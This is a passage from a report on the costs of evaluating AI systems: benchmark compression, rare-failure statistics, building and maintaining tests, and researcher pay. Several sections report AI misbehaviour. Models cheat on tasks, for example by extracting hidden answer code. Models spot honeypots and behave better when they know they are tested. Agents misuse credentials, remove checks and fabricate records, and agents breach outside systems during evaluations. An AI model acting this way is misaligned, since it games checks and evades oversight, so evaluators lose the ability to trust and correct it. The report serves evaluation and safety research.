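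This filter removed 44–70% of the tasks, which makes a test about 1.8 to 3.3 times cheaper. Hugging Face puts the range at 2 to 3.5 times. The best selection method still ranked about 90% of pairs of agents correctly in the hardest ranking check, which used agents with unfamiliar scaffolds.

Running only the informative tasks lowers the marginal cost of an evaluation once, from about $723 to about $276 for a typical agent on the six filtered benchmarks with price data. To find out which tasks are informative, someone first has to run perhaps ten agents on all of them. Over 100 agents, the average cost would fall to about $321. The marginal cost would stay at $276 after the tenth agent until the tasks became too easy and someone had to choose new ones.

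The filter has a more serious drawback for safety work. Ndzomga found that shortened tests predicted absolute scores much less well than rankings, and advises against using them to make absolute claims about ability. A company deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it can carry out a dangerous task at all, not just how it ranks against other models. The filter also removes the hardest tasks, where a new dangerous ability would first show up, and the easiest tasks, where a rare failure would show up.

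According to Hugging Face, no general method exists for compressing tests that involve training models. Developers can make these tests cheaper by measuring less. For example, a version of PaperBench that checks the agent's code without running it costs about $4,200, but it can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen quickly, but testing the newest models keeps getting more expensive. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) measured both trends in *The Price of Progress*, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a benchmark by the price per token at the time.

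The cost of reaching a given score fell roughly five- to tenfold a year, while the cost of running whichever model held the record rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The estimated fall is fairly solid for science questions (5.3-fold, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.4 to 11.5) and competition mathematics (11.7-fold, 5.3 to 25.9). For software problems, the interval runs from 0.7 to 32, so costs may have stayed the same or risen.

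The cost of reaching a given score can fall while the cost of reaching the record score rises, because the record keeps increasing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of running a model falls tenfold, but improving performance by another 1% takes 100 times as much computing. The new record then costs ten times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old record now costs a tenth of its former price.

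A note by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, describes the same relationship with a curve s(x), where s is an agent's score after spending x. Better models move the curve to the left, so reaching a given score takes less spending. But if the curve is still rising at the evaluator's spending limit, the measured score understates what the agent can do. The evaluator has to spend more to find out where the curve flattens.

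METR notes that many published results roughly follow the logarithmic curve from the start of this report, this time within a single evaluation.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference higher limits make in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. At the UK AI Security Institute, they raised the number of tokens each model could use per attempt, summarised earlier work when it grew too long, and let models submit answers more than once. Each model made five attempts per task under each condition. The table compares the usual limit, or the top of the usual range, with the raised one for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026.

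| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) | Extra tokens allowed per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 0.4 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 0.8 million |
| Terminal-Bench (computer tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2 million |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 31 million |
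| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 52 million |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. McFadyen and colleagues also caution that a flat curve may reflect how they ran the models. Still, raising the limit was well worth the money on some tests but not on others, and evaluators may have to pay for the larger runs to find out which.

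Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more consistently. An evaluation can therefore underestimate this year's model if it uses a budget limit that was high enough for last year's.

In one simulated cyberattack, the Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, lists the September price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as $10 per million input tokens, with a 90% discount for text that the model has already processed. If nearly all the tokens qualified for the discount, an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost about $100, more than 50 times the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average for a single rollout. Five such attempts would cost about $500.

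Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. The cost of getting a particular score also varies greatly between models available at the same time. In April, three models got the same score on the index but cost about $900, $1,200 and $4,800 to run through all of it (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

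An evaluator could save money by waiting. In the May 2025 talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier estimates that thorough and timely testing of new abilities might cost millions of dollars a year. If costs keep falling five- to tenfold a year, a $1 million evaluation would cost $100,000 to $200,000 if the evaluator waited a year. But the ability being tested would also be five to ten times cheaper to use by then, so the warning would come after many more people had access to the ability.

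Cottier estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much slower fall, partly because they count the extra tokens that reasoning models use and leave out the earliest years. The case for testing early holds even at the slower rate.

### What certainty costs

The score from a single pass through a benchmark can also vary a lot by chance. If an agent solves half of 100 different tasks, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it to 2.5 points takes 400 tasks, and halving it again to 1.25 takes 1,600. At a constant $1.84 per rollout, the first halving costs an extra $552 and the second an extra $2,208.

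Running an agent again on the same 100 tasks helps less than adding new ones. Repeat runs average out the agent's luck on those 100 tasks but don't measure how it would do on others. Hugging Face estimates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000, compared with $40,000 for one run. The eight runs would reduce the error due to luck by a factor of about 2.8.

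Showing that a failure is rare costs much more. If a model fails with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, an evaluator needs about 3/p runs without a failure, enough to bring that chance down to 5%.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Cost at $1.84 per run | Cost at $100 per run |
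|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $552 | $30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $5,520 | $300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $55,200 | $3 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | $552,000 | $30 million |

The price per run is constant, but each tenfold gain in assurance costs ten times as much as the last. At $1.84 per run, lowering the demonstrated limit on the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 costs about $5,000, and lowering it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 costs about $497,000. METR suggests counting reliability in "nines", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Counted this way, demonstrated reliability grows logarithmically with spending.

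These low rates matter because people use popular models so often. With a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, a model that people use a million times a day would fail ten times a day. Nobody would spend half a million dollars to rule out a higher rate if the failures were only annoying, but even this rate might be too high if one failure could help someone build a weapon.

The table also assumes that no run fails. If one does, the evaluator needs about 4.7/p runs in total to support the same claim, instead of 3/p. A model can be safe enough and still fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 2,000, it has only about a 22% chance of completing the 3,000 failure-free runs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. If its true rate is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 74%.

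The biggest assumption is that the runs are independent and resemble real use. Suppose an evaluator writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times. If the model always fails in some kinds of scenario and never in others, 3,000 runs without a failure give no more evidence than 30 independent runs. They rule out failure rates above about 1 in 10, whereas 3,000 independent runs would rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000.

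A real agent's results on repeated runs of the same task are partly correlated. On a customer-service benchmark that Hugging Face cites, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight runs. If each run had had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would have been below 2%. The agent must have succeeded consistently on some tasks and rarely on others, so repeating one task is little help in predicting how it will do on another.

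If a model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in real use, paying for more runs won't correct the error. The extra runs only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves when it recognises a test.

Better sampling could make rare failures much cheaper to study. Suppose nearly all of a model's failures happen in 1% of situations, such as when it has access to passwords and is about to miss a deadline. To rule out an overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000, an evaluator then only has to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 within those situations. That takes 3,000 runs instead of 300,000 and cuts the cost from $552,000 to about $5,500. This assumes that failures elsewhere are negligible, which the cheaper test doesn't check.

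Another method, for failures that develop in stages, is to save the state of a run after each stage and start new runs from there. Suppose a model has to find a loophole, decide to use it and then hide what it did, and each stage has a 2% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The complete failure then happens once in 125,000 runs on average. With 1,000 runs per stage, or 3,000 in total, the estimated failure rate would have a standard error of just under 40% of the rate itself. Ordinary testing would need about 850,000 runs for the same precision, almost 300 times as many. The method works only if the evaluator knows the stages and has enough saved states that the new runs don't all begin from the same unusual one.

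In both examples, knowing how models fail makes many test runs unnecessary. Alignment research could therefore lower the marginal cost of evaluation, but only for failures it has already explained.

### Sharing, screening and containment

Some evaluation spending duplicates earlier work. A developer, a university group, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run the same model on the same benchmark, because most published results give only a final score. Hugging Face recommends publishing the full record of every run in a common format, so that other groups can study the run without paying to repeat it.

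Kapoor and colleagues published their records of 2.5 billion tokens of model calls, which Ndzomga's study of shorter tests relied on. They also built shared software that cut the work of setting up a benchmark from up to a week of one person's time to hours. Building the software is a fixed cost that makes every later evaluation cheaper.

Hugging Face claims that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. That is plausible for tests like PaperBench, which nobody has found a general way to compress, but on agent benchmarks, using each result twice saves at most 50%, while Ndzomga's filter cuts the number of tasks by 63% overall. Some repetition is also worth paying for, because an auditor who relies on a developer's records can find mistakes in the analysis but has to trust that the developer ran the test honestly.

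Shared records can also reveal wasted spending. Kapoor and colleagues paid for one set of customer-service evaluations but had to discard the results after they used an AI system to read the logs and found that the scaffold contained examples from the benchmark.

Cheap screening can reduce the cost of finding failures. Suppose evaluators have 1,000 situations to test at $1.84 each, and a quick check costing $0.02 per situation picks out 100 that look risky. Checking all 1,000 and testing only those 100 costs $204 instead of $1,840. If the check catches 90% of the situations in which the model fails, each failure found costs about an eighth as much as it would if they tested everything. But the evaluators can't conclude that the other 900 situations are safe, because they will include failures that the check can't recognise.

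Containing the models being tested raises costs. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. At the end of August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after another incident, OpenAI said it would pause most training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models.

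Some costs are fixed, such as building a test network with no route to the internet. Others recur with every run, such as having a second model monitor the agent. If monitoring added $1 per rollout, the 300,000 rollouts needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would cost another $300,000.

Pausing an evaluation doesn't change the price per rollout, but the staff still need to be paid. Ten evaluators at $150 an hour cost $240,000 over four 40-hour weeks, six times as much as all 21,730 rollouts on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Most of the evaluators could probably do other useful work during the pause. The delay is harder to make up for if outsiders get access to a comparable model before the tests resume.

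## The cost of building evaluations and keeping them useful

The price of running a test doesn't include the cost of building it. No test stays useful indefinitely, and someone has to build a new one once the newest models solve nearly every task in it or detect that it is a test.

If a test costs B to build and r to run on each model, and evaluators use it on N models before it stops providing new information, the average cost per model is B/N + r. Suppose a test costs $1 million to build and evaluators run it on 20 models a year. If it stays useful for two years, building it adds $25,000 to the cost of testing each model. If it stays useful for only six months, building it adds $100,000.

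Building a test is a fixed cost for as long as the test stays useful, so testing one more model costs only r. But a funder who wants evaluators to keep up with the newest models has to pay B again each time a test stops being useful. This funder is buying months of working tests, and the marginal cost of another month can rise even while the price of a run falls.

### What a test costs to build

Evaluation builders have to write the tasks, measure how well skilled people do on them, check everything for mistakes, and keep the problems and answers out of models' training data. Even a set of questions can be expensive. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions written by experts, cost roughly $100,000.

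For long tasks, measuring how well people perform can cost more than designing the task. Designing one TasteVal task costs about $4,500, and two 40-hour attempts by experts cost $12,000, at the $150 an hour Anthropic paid people in its second experiment.

METR's task suite shows in more detail what the money is spent on. METR uses it to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. For the first version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) combined 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They paid people to attempt the tasks, offered bonuses and recorded their screens. About 460 attempts produced 286 successes, and the researchers estimated the time for tasks that nobody completed.

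METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says the people were professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. METR sets a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so it pays for failed attempts but can't use them in that calculation. The table shows what three successful attempts would cost at $150 an hour. The last column assumes that people fail as often as they did in METR's first version and that a failure takes as long as a success.

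| Length of task | Three successful attempts | With failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $450 | about $720 |
| 16 hours | $7,200 | about $11,600 |
| 160 hours | $72,000 | about $116,000 |

People probably fail more often on longer tasks, so the last figure may be too low. One of METR's published example tasks is to write software that matches payments across time zones and currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and people took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph*. Three successes at that task would cost about $10,600.

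These costs affect what evaluators choose to test. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR explaining that very few of its tasks punish a single mistake, partly because tasks that do would make human measurements more expensive. If one slip ruins an attempt, more people fail, and evaluators have to pay for more attempts. But many dangerous activities punish single mistakes, so a suite without such tasks may overstate how well a model would do at those activities.

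Saving money on human participants can also distort an evaluation's results. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with METR's human participants and estimates the task length at which people start to do better. Weak human results can make this estimate absurd, as the figure in the title shows. The estimate drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks. METR's usual method doesn't depend on this crossing point, but it does use the time the same participants took to complete tasks.

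### Why long tasks are scarce

In January 2026, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the suite, with 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14, and only five take 16 hours or more. METR measured human times for just five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The suite also contains less independent evidence than the number of tasks suggests. The tasks come from about 80 families (METR, 2026), and a family can contain up to 20 somewhat similar tasks. Writing another variant is cheaper than inventing a new task, but a model that solves one variant often solves the others too.

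METR needs long tasks because of how it calculates the horizon. It fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to task length, then finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves almost every task, many different curves fit the results about equally well.

The new tasks made the estimates more precise, but only briefly. For Claude Opus 4.5, version 1.1 reduced the ratio of the top of the 95% confidence interval to the bottom from 11.5 to 4.3. Three weeks later, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a ratio of 13, according to Lee (2026) in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

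In its progress report for February, METR (2026) called the expanded suite nearly saturated. On 8 May, just over three months after releasing the suite, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Longer tasks would extend the suite's range, but at a steeply rising cost. METR found that the time horizon doubled about every 131 days among models released since 2023. If that continues, the suite will need tasks twice as long as its present longest ones to stay useful for another 131 days. At a constant hourly rate, the cost of human attempts at each of the longest tasks would then double every 131 days, or rise about sevenfold each year.

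Going from 16-hour to 160-hour tasks would keep the evaluation useful for about 14 more months on this trend, but each task would require ten times as much human work. Even 50 new 32-hour tasks, with only two human attempts each, would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, or $480,000 at $150 an hour, not counting the cost of writing the tasks.

One way for evaluators to avoid this cost is to estimate how long people would take, as METR already does for most of its long tasks. Estimates are much cheaper, but they reflect less reliably what people can actually do. METR changed the human time for 26 tasks when it prepared version 1.1.

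Another option is to give a continuous score instead of a pass or a fail, which gets more information from each attempt. METR (2026) has tried this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and proposes measuring the budget at which people become better value than AI agents. But METR notes in its survey of such measures that this comparison stops giving a finite number once agents beat people at every budget.

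An evaluator can also restrict the model. In one set of tests, the UK AI Security Institute limited models to 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps the test useful for comparing models, but people who misuse a model aren't bound by it.

METR has since built longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and said that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

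### Errors that survive checking

Experts proposed, vetted and edited the problems in METR's first suite over several rounds, a process Marcus praises even though he thinks the time-horizon measure rests on a flawed premise. Yet METR later removed 15 of the 170 tasks and changed another 53, or 40% in total, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring was wrong or models could easily cheat.

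Other builders have found similar problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its set of advanced mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them. In February of that year, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Even if all the problems it didn't examine are sound, about 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

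Automated tests can also accept poor work. A study listed in METR's *Notes* found that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written fixes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Having maintainers judge every fix would be more accurate, but the evaluator would have to pay for their time in each evaluation.

Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. If 5% of the answers are wrong, they could account for at most one in 12 failures by a model that scores 40%, but for every failure by a model that scores 95%. Keeping the test useful at high scores therefore requires checking the answers more thoroughly, which costs more when few people can solve the problems.

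Repairing a test also makes new scores harder to compare with old ones. Under version 1.1, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR had published horizons for 33 models under the old version but recalculated only 14, partly because some models were no longer publicly available.

An evaluation at METR takes at least one or two weeks, although its roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in about a day. It takes longer because software breaks, tasks need repairs, and afterward several people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated.

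That review can determine the result. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
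| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | |

Excluding the cheating gave such a wide interval because it removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

Builders also have to protect their tasks from leaks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found that models had seen some of the problems during training. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and when it tests an open model, it has to find a computing provider that retains no data. Keeping tasks private is not always enough. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks in METR's first suite took between one and four hours, the range in which leading models fell during 2025, and that their topics were public. A developer could therefore improve its result by training on those topics, perhaps without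 meaning to.

### From capability tests to safety tests

Epoch AI declared FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of its math benchmark, saturated about 14 months after launching it. At launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version.

FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified and METR's suite all measure what models can do. If a model fails such a test, its developer can argue that it is too weak to cause a particular kind of harm. Once a model passes every task, the test shows only that its ability exceeds what the hardest task requires. Saturation therefore removes the evidence for the safety claim just as models become more capable.

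METR's own test suite couldn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol could fully automate AI research. METR judged that the model could not, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. That evidence may well be right, but it is weaker than watching the model fail a set of tasks that METR designed.

Tests of how a model tends to behave don't need the human comparison that is the largest item in METR's budget. An evaluator can measure how often a model deceives users without measuring how often people do. These tests can still be expensive if runs are long or failures are rare, and their results can be harder to interpret. A model that never misbehaves in the test may be safe, or its developer may have trained it on similar situations. Agents in Anthropic's experiments similarly improved on one benchmark without improving on others.

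Weaknesses can also become more expensive to find as safeguards improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way around one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later. At $150 an hour, the cost of finding one rose from $25 to more than $1,000. A funder who counted only weaknesses found per dollar would record a large fall in productivity, even though the main change was better safeguards.

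### When models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. In a November study that METR summarises in its notes, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart. Often they notice that the environment looks fake, or that the task is a honeypot, a situation designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

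OpenAI says its models get better at detecting evaluations with each generation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). More capable models more easily detect inconsistent replies from tools, artificial data, or obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction. A setting realistic enough for one generation can therefore be detected as artificial by the next. Replaying real, anonymised conversations doesn't fully solve the problem, because the simulated tools may still give inconsistent answers.

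The problem also affects Chinese models. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that these models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

A study by Hsu and Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, suggests that evaluators can't correct for this simply by assuming that models behave better when they notice a test. The study compared how six models behaved on a test of whether a model respects warnings with how they behaved in similar situations during real use of OpenAI's programming tool. All six did worse on the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

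The models' written reasoning offers a possible explanation. It mentioned being tested in 57–84% of the test attempts, compared with 5–24% of the real cases. When the reasoning correctly identified the test as one of respecting warnings, the model succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it instead described a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data, the model succeeded only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because it treated the warnings themselves as an attack. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests with real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

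Awareness of being tested can also hide misbehaviour. By early November, the LessWrong user peralice had reported that models often keep cheating even when they are obviously being tested, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 soon became an exception. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes adding a line to one honeypot environment saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

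Across peralice's whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5. Yet it exploited a scoring weakness in an ordinary programming task. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, the benchmark had started to measure how well a model spots a honeypot, and peralice learned this only by looking closely at individual runs.

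Evaluators then have to decide what to do with tests that a model may have recognised. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic had a judge model examine the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. The judge linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. An evaluator who discarded all such transcripts would need about 175 audits to get 100 usable transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and about 147 for Opus 5. The extra audits are affordable, but the remaining transcripts might not be representative. cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

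The obvious way to make models less likely to recognise tests is to make the tests more realistic. Anthropic now starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Anthropic acknowledges that its measures of test awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more often than it can detect. Outside evaluators can use a company's internal transcripts only if the company shares them. Redwood Research considers current alignment assessments less reliable than developers claim, partly because models are probably aware of the tests.

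Keeping a behavioural test realistic is therefore a recurring cost, because developers may have to rebuild its setting for each new generation of models. They can leave a mathematics problem unchanged until models solve it.

### Sharing tools and automating the work

Some costs of building evaluations are falling because evaluators share software. METR wrote its own system for running tests, Vivaria, in 2023. It later switched to Inspect, a free framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops and many other groups use, so METR no longer has to maintain such a system alone.

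Before switching from Vivaria to Inspect, METR checked that the change didn't distort its results. It ran five models on the old tasks under both systems. All the time horizons under Inspect fell within the old confidence intervals, although two models, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. Only three tasks showed a statistically significant difference, fewer than one would expect by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Three models run on the new suite under both systems also got very similar results.

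METR (2026) has released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations on a large scale. Its intended users include at least one government unit. Such tools mainly save programming time. If shared software cuts the work of setting up a benchmark from 40 hours to four, it saves $5,400 at $150 an hour, which is less than the cost of three human attempts at a single 16-hour task at the same rate.

Tasks are harder to share than software because every extra user makes a leak more likely. One organisation can keep the tasks secret and test everyone's models, as METR does, but then its staff capacity limits how many models it can test. METR's list of recent models without a time horizon has included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and METR says limited capacity may force it to skip some releases entirely.

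AI systems can also write the tests. In 2022, Anthropic used language models to write more than 150 evaluations and reported that this greatly reduced the effort involved. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes newer tools that go further. Petri, the auditing tool that Chen and colleagues used, has AI agents create test situations for other models. Bloom generates tests for whatever behaviour the user specifies and does not need an answer key. Both are free, so outside groups can use them without paying for their development.

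If an agent invents a new test for each model, the test can't leak in advance and doesn't saturate in the usual way. OpenAI uses a similar approach, giving auditing agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them and fabricated records without telling the user. This approach moves most of the expense from building a test to running it, and the expense can grow with every model tested.

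Checking whether such tools work is harder than comparing Vivaria with Inspect, because nobody knows all the flaws in a real model. Anthropic has therefore released AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with deliberately planted hidden behaviours, so that anyone can count how many an auditing method finds. In another experiment, Anthropic found that its audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. These checks are useful, and many groups can reuse the models once someone has built them. But a method that finds planted flaws may still miss those that arise by accident, and concealed sabotage would be harder to catch than open sabotage.

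Automated tools need upkeep as well. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and a second version in January 2026, which added 70 scenarios and improved the measures against evaluation awareness. In March it reported a way to measure how easily a reader can tell Petri's transcripts from real use, and tested whether giving the auditing agent real company resources made them harder to tell apart.

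The greatest saving would come if AI systems could decide what to test and design the whole evaluation. For its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models in Anthropic's 2022 project had an easier task because people had already chosen the behaviours to test. Deciding what is worth measuring is closer to the hard-to-supervise tasks that Bowkis and colleagues describe. As long as models do this badly, every new kind of evaluation will need time from experienced evaluators, even if an agent can write the individual questions cheaply.

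## Researchers, salaries and the limits of hiring

Experienced evaluators are scarce, and so are senior researchers who can choose a problem and tell whether the answer is right. A funder with more money can offer them higher pay, but if that attracts few extra people, much of the money goes to people who would have done the same work for less. Output here means person-years of work, regardless of what they produce.

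### How a bigger budget turns into higher pay

How much work the money buys depends on the elasticity of supply, e, which is the percentage by which the workforce grows when pay rises by 1%. If pay rises by a factor of w, the workforce grows by a factor of w^e, so the wage bill grows by a factor of w^(1+e). When a field's wage bill grows by a factor of g, pay therefore rises by a factor of g^(1/(1+e)) and the workforce grows by a factor of g^(e/(1+e)). The table shows the effects of doubling the wage bill.

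| Elasticity (e) | Rise in pay | Rise in workforce | Cost to the field of one more worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 26% | 3 times a salary |
| 1 | 41% | 41% | 2 times a salary |
| 3 | 19% | 68% | 1.33 times a salary |
| Very large | almost none | almost 100% | 1 salary |

If the elasticity of labor supply is 1 and researchers are paid $200,000, hiring one more costs the field $400,000. Half of that is the new researcher's salary, and the other half is raises for everyone else, which are tiny per person but add up to $200,000. The workforce q grows with spending x along the curve q = kx^b, where b = e/(1+e) and e is the elasticity, so an elasticity of 1 makes the workforce proportional to the square root of spending. Returns to spending therefore diminish even if every recruit is as good as the last and the tasks never get harder.

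The extra pay is a cost to a funder trying to buy safety work, but it isn't wasted from society's point of view, because researchers can spend it or give it away.

The formula describes a whole field. One small foundation can usually hire two more people at the going rate without changing it, so its marginal cost looks constant even when the field's is rising. The going rate also depends on AI companies, which compete for many of the same people. If their offers push pay up by 25%, a nonprofit with ten researchers on $200,000 needs another $500,000 a year to keep them. That shifts the whole cost curve up, even if safety funders spend nothing extra.

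### What happened when governments spent more on research

The best-known evidence that some research funding goes to higher pay rather than more research comes from the United States. Most spending on research and development is salaries, as Goolsbee (1998) notes in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* Using wage data from a large household survey, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, most of all in defence-related specialities such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Companies without government contracts then had to pay more for the same staff, so public funding crowded out some private research.

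Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a column about the study, adds that the data ran from 1968 to 1994 and that mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who had little to do with defence, saw no such gains. The column also claims that most of the money went into salaries. Goolsbee is more careful in his own summary, where he writes that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves are perhaps 30 to 50% too high. That would mean higher pay accounted for between a little under a quarter and a third of the apparent increase in research.

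Later studies disagree about how general the effect is. Wolff and Reinthaler (2008), in *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, found that across a panel of rich countries, subsidies raised research spending by roughly 20% more than research employment. They took the difference as a sign of higher pay. But Thomson and Jensen (2010), in *The Effects of Public Subsidies on R&D Employment*, point out that companies might instead have bought more equipment, and that the comparison left out tax breaks, which governments often use in place of grants.

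Thomson and Jensen avoided the problem of prices by counting research workers instead of spending. If a tax break mainly raised pay, the number of workers should respond less than spending does. The published version, *The Effects of Government Subsidies on Business R&D Employment* (2013), covers 25 countries and finds that the number of workers responded slightly more than spending had in earlier studies. They conclude that higher pay has not seriously distorted those studies. None of this research measures how good the workers are, so a rise in pay could also mean that employers hired better people.

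The two findings are consistent if the supply of researchers is less elastic in narrow specialities than across business research as a whole. Goolsbee's own figures give some support for this, since pay rose for the particular kinds of engineer whose work the government was funding. In AI safety, employers can hire competent machine-learning engineers from a large industry, but hardly anyone has spent ten years studying how models deceive people.

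Persuading established scientists to change subject is expensive too. Kyle Myers used data on targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of biomedical research, and found that moving a scientist even to a slightly different topic takes a substantial amount of money, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2020). The extra cost may be offset, however, because more productive scientists seem to pursue these grants.

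### The doubling of the NIH budget

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress raised the NIH's yearly budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) uses this increase to study how a sudden rise in funding affects a research field. The budget rose by 76% after adjusting for consumer prices and by 66% after adjusting for the prices of biomedical research. Research therefore became about 6% more expensive relative to other goods over five years, a real but modest effect.

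But the number of research posts grew much more slowly than the budget. During the doubling, full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13% and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a doctorate) by 18%. Much of the growth in postdocs came from people born abroad, about half of whom had also trained abroad. Some of the rest of the money went into larger grants. Freeman and Van Reenen's figures for the NIH's standard research grant show that between 1997 and 2003 the number of awards rose by 21%, while the average award, before adjusting for inflation, rose by 48%. A larger grant can pay for more staff, more equipment or higher salaries, and the figures don't separate these uses.

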